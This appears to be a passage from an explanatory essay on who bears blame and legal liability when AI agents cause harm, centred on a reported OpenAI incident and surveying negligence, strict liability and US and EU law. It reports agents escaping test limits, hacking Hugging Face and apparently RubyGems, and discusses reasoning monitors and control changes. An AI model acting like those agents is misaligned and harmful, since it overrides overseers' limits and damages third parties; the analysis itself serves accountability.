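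Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood's three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, according to beSpacific's repost of METR's account (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, after most of the warnings. They took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the safeguards, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their findings wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American crash investigators.

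### Who could have prevented it?

OpenAI set the objective, trained the model, chose the safeguards, gave the instructions and monitored the results. It therefore occupied all five of Hilbert's layers, and there is no separate user or deployer to share the blame. Hugging Face's software had flaws, and some of its customers had left passwords or similar credentials on public websites. These weaknesses helped make the break-in possible, but they don't make the victims responsible for it.

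Within OpenAI, the people who designed the training could have rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible. The people who set up the test could have monitored it more closely. The on-call team could have stopped it in June, and the leaders could have kept it closed in July. None of these groups had all the information, and each could say that another team was better placed to act.

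The lack of monitoring is the hardest of these to excuse. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and it used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved the monitors in response to the incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

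In terms of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the monitors would probably have reduced the risk a good deal at a moderate extra cost, since OpenAI had already built them. If so, the company is significantly blameworthy on any reasonable choice of *N*. Abandoning the tests would have been safer still but much more costly, because OpenAI needs them to decide which safeguards its products require. People who weigh costs differently could reasonably disagree about whether it should have done that. Nobody has published estimates of the probabilities, so any exact degree of blame would be a guess.

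Blaming any individual is much harder. The on-call adviser is the human closest to the decision that now looks worst, and so the most likely moral crumple zone. If OpenAI gave the adviser no clear rule about when to stop a test, most of the blame for the advice belongs to whoever should have written one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model and locked away its weights. It disabled ExploitGym, separated its test computers more strictly from the internet, and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during tool use in training or tests if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. Staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI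 is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can restart it.

OpenAI is also changing what its models learn. It is making more use of scoring programs that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping or asking for help when the task is impossible. It is building exercises to teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

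A company can improve its precautions after an accident without admitting that the old ones were negligent, because it may have learned something it couldn't have known before. But none of these changes depends on the details of the attack. A rule about who can stop a test would have been just as useful in June, when the staff who looked into the alarm already knew that the agents were communicating.

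OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so a developer whose agents break out of a test in the same way next year will not be able to claim that it didn't know this could happen. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since been found to have hacked companies and interfered with government websites, and that calls to make the developers legally responsible are growing.

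## How does the law assign responsibility for what AI systems do?

A court can make a developer pay for harm without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. Suppose a bakery's delivery driver carelessly backs a van into someone's front wall. The bakery normally has to pay for the repair, even if it chose the driver well and trained him properly. Nobody needs to resent the bakery for this to make sense. If the bakery doesn't pay, the owner of the wall will have to, and it is the bakery that profits from sending out vans and decides how to train its drivers.

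A criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a penalty, so most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. An AI agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though nobody had that state of mind.

People can also take on a moral duty that no court will enforce. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge for AI companies because the companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

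### Teaching a company with money

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley predicted that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models if they knew they would be liable for the results, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His reasoning resembles Schlick's view of punishment as education, which works better as a theory of liability than of blame, because a company can respond to the prospect of paying even if nobody in it feels guilty.

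The best-known test of what the law of negligence should teach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand said that whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of that precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

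*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on monitoring its agents. Without monitoring, there is a 1% chance that the agents will cause a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. This is more than the monitoring costs, so failing to monitor is negligent. A developer that expects courts to apply this test will pay for monitoring to avoid an expected bill of $5 million, even if it cares only about profit.

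This calculation assumes that monitoring would remove the whole risk. If monitoring only cut the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.7%, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.003 × $500 million, or $1.5 million, and a developer could omit monitoring without being negligent.

Hand's test resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness, but it measures harm and precautions in the same unit, so it doesn't need their number *N*. Someone still has to put a price on a death or a leaked address. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done more often than they do this calculation.

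### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the loss whether or not it took care. In the example, it would still buy the monitoring because $2 million is less than $5 million. The two rules lead to different decisions when no precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose the only effective monitoring costs $8 million, and the developer would make a $3 million profit by releasing the agent without it. Under negligence, the developer can release the agent and keep the profit, while other people bear an expected loss of $5 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $2 million, so it has a reason not to release the agent at all.

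Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions nobody else has thought of. To win a negligence case, the victim usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. This is hard when the developer knows far more about its model than the victim.

But strict liability can also prevent the release of a useful agent. If the agent's users would gain $4 million more than they pay for it, its total benefit is $7 million, which exceeds the expected loss. The developer would receive only $3 million of that benefit, so it still would not release the agent. It could charge users more, but this won't always be possible.

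People may not learn from either rule. The table shows the incentive in the original example, where monitoring costs $2 million and removes all of the risk.

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay without monitoring | Does it have a financial reason to buy monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full, and victims always trace the harm to it | $5 million | Yes |
| It has only $100 million | 1% of $100 million, or $1 million | No |
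| Victims trace the harm to it one time in five | A fifth of $5 million, or $1 million | No |
| Insurance covers everything, and the premium doesn't depend on its precautions | Only the premium, which it pays either way | No |

Each problem has a partial remedy. A government can require companies to hold enough money or insurance for the harm they might cause. Insurers can charge less for monitored agents or refuse to cover unmonitored ones. Courts can award more than the victim lost, to make up for the cases that nobody traces. In the third row, an award of five times the loss would restore the expected bill to $5 million.

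Harm caused by AI agents may be especially hard to trace. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new signups. Independent researchers only later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating. If an agent left fewer clues, its developer might never have to pay for the harm it caused.

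Liability can also discourage companies from monitoring their AI agents. A company that keeps detailed records of its agents' misconduct creates evidence that victims can use against it. Some companies may therefore monitor less unless the law penalises them for failing to monitor.

### The chatbot that got an airline's policy wrong

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot involved only a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website correctly stated that Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel.

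In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer claimed a fare difference from the airline, which argued that it could not be liable for its chatbot's information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

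The tribunal found Air Canada liable for a form of negligence, because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its wrong answer. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a judge can decide who should pay without settling much about the nature of a chatbot.

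American agency law leads to a similar result. According to Dickinson Wright, a leading restatement of that law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. This makes it harder for companies to escape liability. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for what an employee did by showing that the employee was acting for their own purposes, but a company can't make this argument about its tools.

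The article's conclusion that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does" is nearly true in contract law, because in almost every American state an order placed by a company's software can bind the company even if no human reviewed it. But it is too simple as a general rule. For example, a passer-by hit by someone's falling ladder usually has to show that the owner was careless, or that the ladder was defective, to get compensation.

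### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 therefore doesn't create strict liability, though it stops a company from using what philosophers call a responsibility gap as a defence. If the student sued the developer of the email agent for negligence, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to send her address. But she would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

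This limit may matter in a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has brought against OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Dickinson Wright quotes the group's position that OpenAI can't escape the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" But the firm notes that computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Ruling out that excuse doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about a break-in while it was happening.

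Other victims have used product liability, the body of law that makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed such claims against a chatbot company to proceed. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to create sexually explicit images of her. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued the chatbot's developer but not the users who asked for the images. She claims both strict liability and negligence, so she could win on one even if she loses on the other.

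Two bills in the US Senate would extend this approach. One, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. Individuals and attorneys general could then sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. One purpose of the bill is to encourage developers to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

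Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers could be liable for financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. If a developer and a deployer had both contributed to a harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either, which would protect victims when one of the two has no money.

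### The European rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

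Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if a software update under the manufacturer's control caused it. When the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely.

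Manufacturers escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, a defence that resembles Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, a developer that never tested its model can't rely on its own ignorance.

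The directive protects only individuals, and only against certain harms: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A company whose systems an AI agent broke into couldn't claim under it. The student couldn't either if her only complaint is that a stranger now has her address, though data protection law might help her.

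In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault led to what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on the law of each member state.

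### When nobody meant to hack

Hacking laws are written for human hackers. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. If a user orders an AI agent to break into a bank, the user intends the break-in. If the agent breaks in because this is the quickest way to finish an innocent task, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it.

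The law recognises other guilty states of mind. If the driver who hit the wall had noticed that reading a message was dangerous and kept reading, he would have been reckless, because he consciously took a serious risk without good reason. If the danger never occurred to him, he was only negligent. Before the attack on Hugging Face, staff at OpenAI knew that the company's agents had escaped some of their limits. This could be evidence of recklessness or negligence, but it isn't evidence that anyone there intended the attack.

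On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. As described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it has separate tests for two groups:

- Operators, who run the agents, would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable, in both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

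The federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

If "recklessly" in the test for operators describes the agent, a court would face the old problem of deciding whether software can consciously take a risk. Hawley seems to have meant the word to describe the human, since he wrote in a newspaper article about his plans that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

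The test for developers is more radical. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly claim not to know about that ability. Most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is the kind of question Hand's test is supposed to answer. A developer could therefore commit a crime through negligence. Many lawyers object to punishing people for risks they didn't notice, because a conviction condemns them in a way that paying damages doesn't.

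Murphy wants that condemnation. He said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Prison also avoids two of the problems with teaching companies by making them pay, since an executive can't insure against serving a sentence and can serve one after the company has gone bankrupt, but it doesn't address harm that nobody traces to its source.

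Hawley's public case for liability goes further than this bill. He compares AI companies to manufacturers who have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone, and cites the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". That principle describes strict liability, but his bill would not hold developers liable if they had reasonable safeguards. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked for more than this at the September hearing. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, and suggested letting consumers sue over an agent's cyberattack.

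The bill has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the proposals that the next Congress may consider, alongside a similar bill from Representative Lori Trahan. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that an association of business leaders has called for AI liability rules. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI and could veto the bill.

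### Moving the bill to the customer

Companies can also shift responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a term binds only those who agreed to it. The student never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms can't prevent her from suing the developer. But if the terms also require the customer to reimburse the developer, the developer could pay her and then bill the head of the research group.

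Who has to pay for the losses an AI agent causes affects who acts to prevent them. Suppose a developer could remove a flaw from its agent for $2 million. The flaw exposes each of the developer's 1,000 business customers to an expected loss of $5,000, or $5 million in total. If the developer has to pay for the losses, it will remove the flaw. If the customers have to pay, and each can protect itself for $4,000, they will spend $4 million on a problem the developer could have solved for half as much. If protection costs each of them $6,000, none of them will buy it, and the flaw will remain.

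Large customers might bargain for a safer agent, but small ones usually have to take the standard terms. But customers can take some precautions more easily than developers can. For example, the head of the research group knows who should have access to the address book, while the agent's developer doesn't. Economists of law therefore often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may be a different party for each kind of failure.

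Legislators can limit these contracts. Under the European directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or reduce what it owes an injured person. Barnes & Thornburg report that Blackburn's draft would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

### Firms, dogs and legal persons

Some proposals start from the relationship between an AI system and the people or organizations behind it. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would attribute the system's conduct to people and firms. An analogy from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center compares AI systems to dogs with owners. A third option is to make the system itself a legal person. The table compares the likely effects of these proposals with those of the AI Agent Accountability Act.

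| Approach | Who pays | Who learns | Who is condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless operators and developers without reasonable safeguards | Companies and their executives | Anyone a court convicts |
| Attribution to people and firms | The person or firm that the system acted for | The same person or firm | Nobody in a civil case, but possibly the firm in a criminal one |
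| The dog analogy | The owner | Owners, and developers if the law treats them as owners | Usually nobody |
| Legal personhood | The system, from its own money or insurance | Perhaps nobody, unless the system or its backers have something to lose | The system, if anyone |

The law already attributes some of what employees do to their company, since a company can't sign a letter or drive a van itself. It could do the same with AI agents. If a firm's agent accessed a computer, the law would treat the firm as having accessed it, and nobody would need to find an employee who did. That wouldn't settle what the firm intended. Courts often attribute an employee's intentions to the company too, but an AI agent may not have any. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count an agent's apparent plan or only what the humans at the firm knew.

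The dog analogy avoids this difficulty because the law can hold a dog's owner liable without deciding whether the dog meant to do wrong. Under the traditional common law, an owner was strictly liable for a bite if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Otherwise the victim usually had to prove negligence. Many American states now make owners pay even for a first bite.

The traditional rule for animals, which holds owners liable if they had reason to know their animal was dangerous, demands more when applied to AI. A dog bite gives the owners of other dogs little reason to suspect their own, but when one copy of a model does something dangerous, everyone who runs the same weights and hears about it has reason to know that their copy might do the same. The analogy is less helpful about developers, because a breeder can't change a puppy after selling it, while a developer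 may be able to retrain or withdraw a model that thousands of people use. If only the person running the model paid damages, the developer would have too little incentive to fix it.

Legal persons can own property, make contracts and appear in court through representatives. Giving AI systems this status need not imply anything about what they are. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and people do not resent it for flooding. The same year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause.

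This could help the victim of an agent whose operator nobody can find, if the agent has money or insurance. But a company could also give a risky agent $100 million, register it as a separate person, and let victims sue the agent for a $500 million loss. Unless courts could hold the company itself liable, the company could lose at most the $100 million, so it would have the same weak incentive to buy monitoring as the developer with only $100 million.
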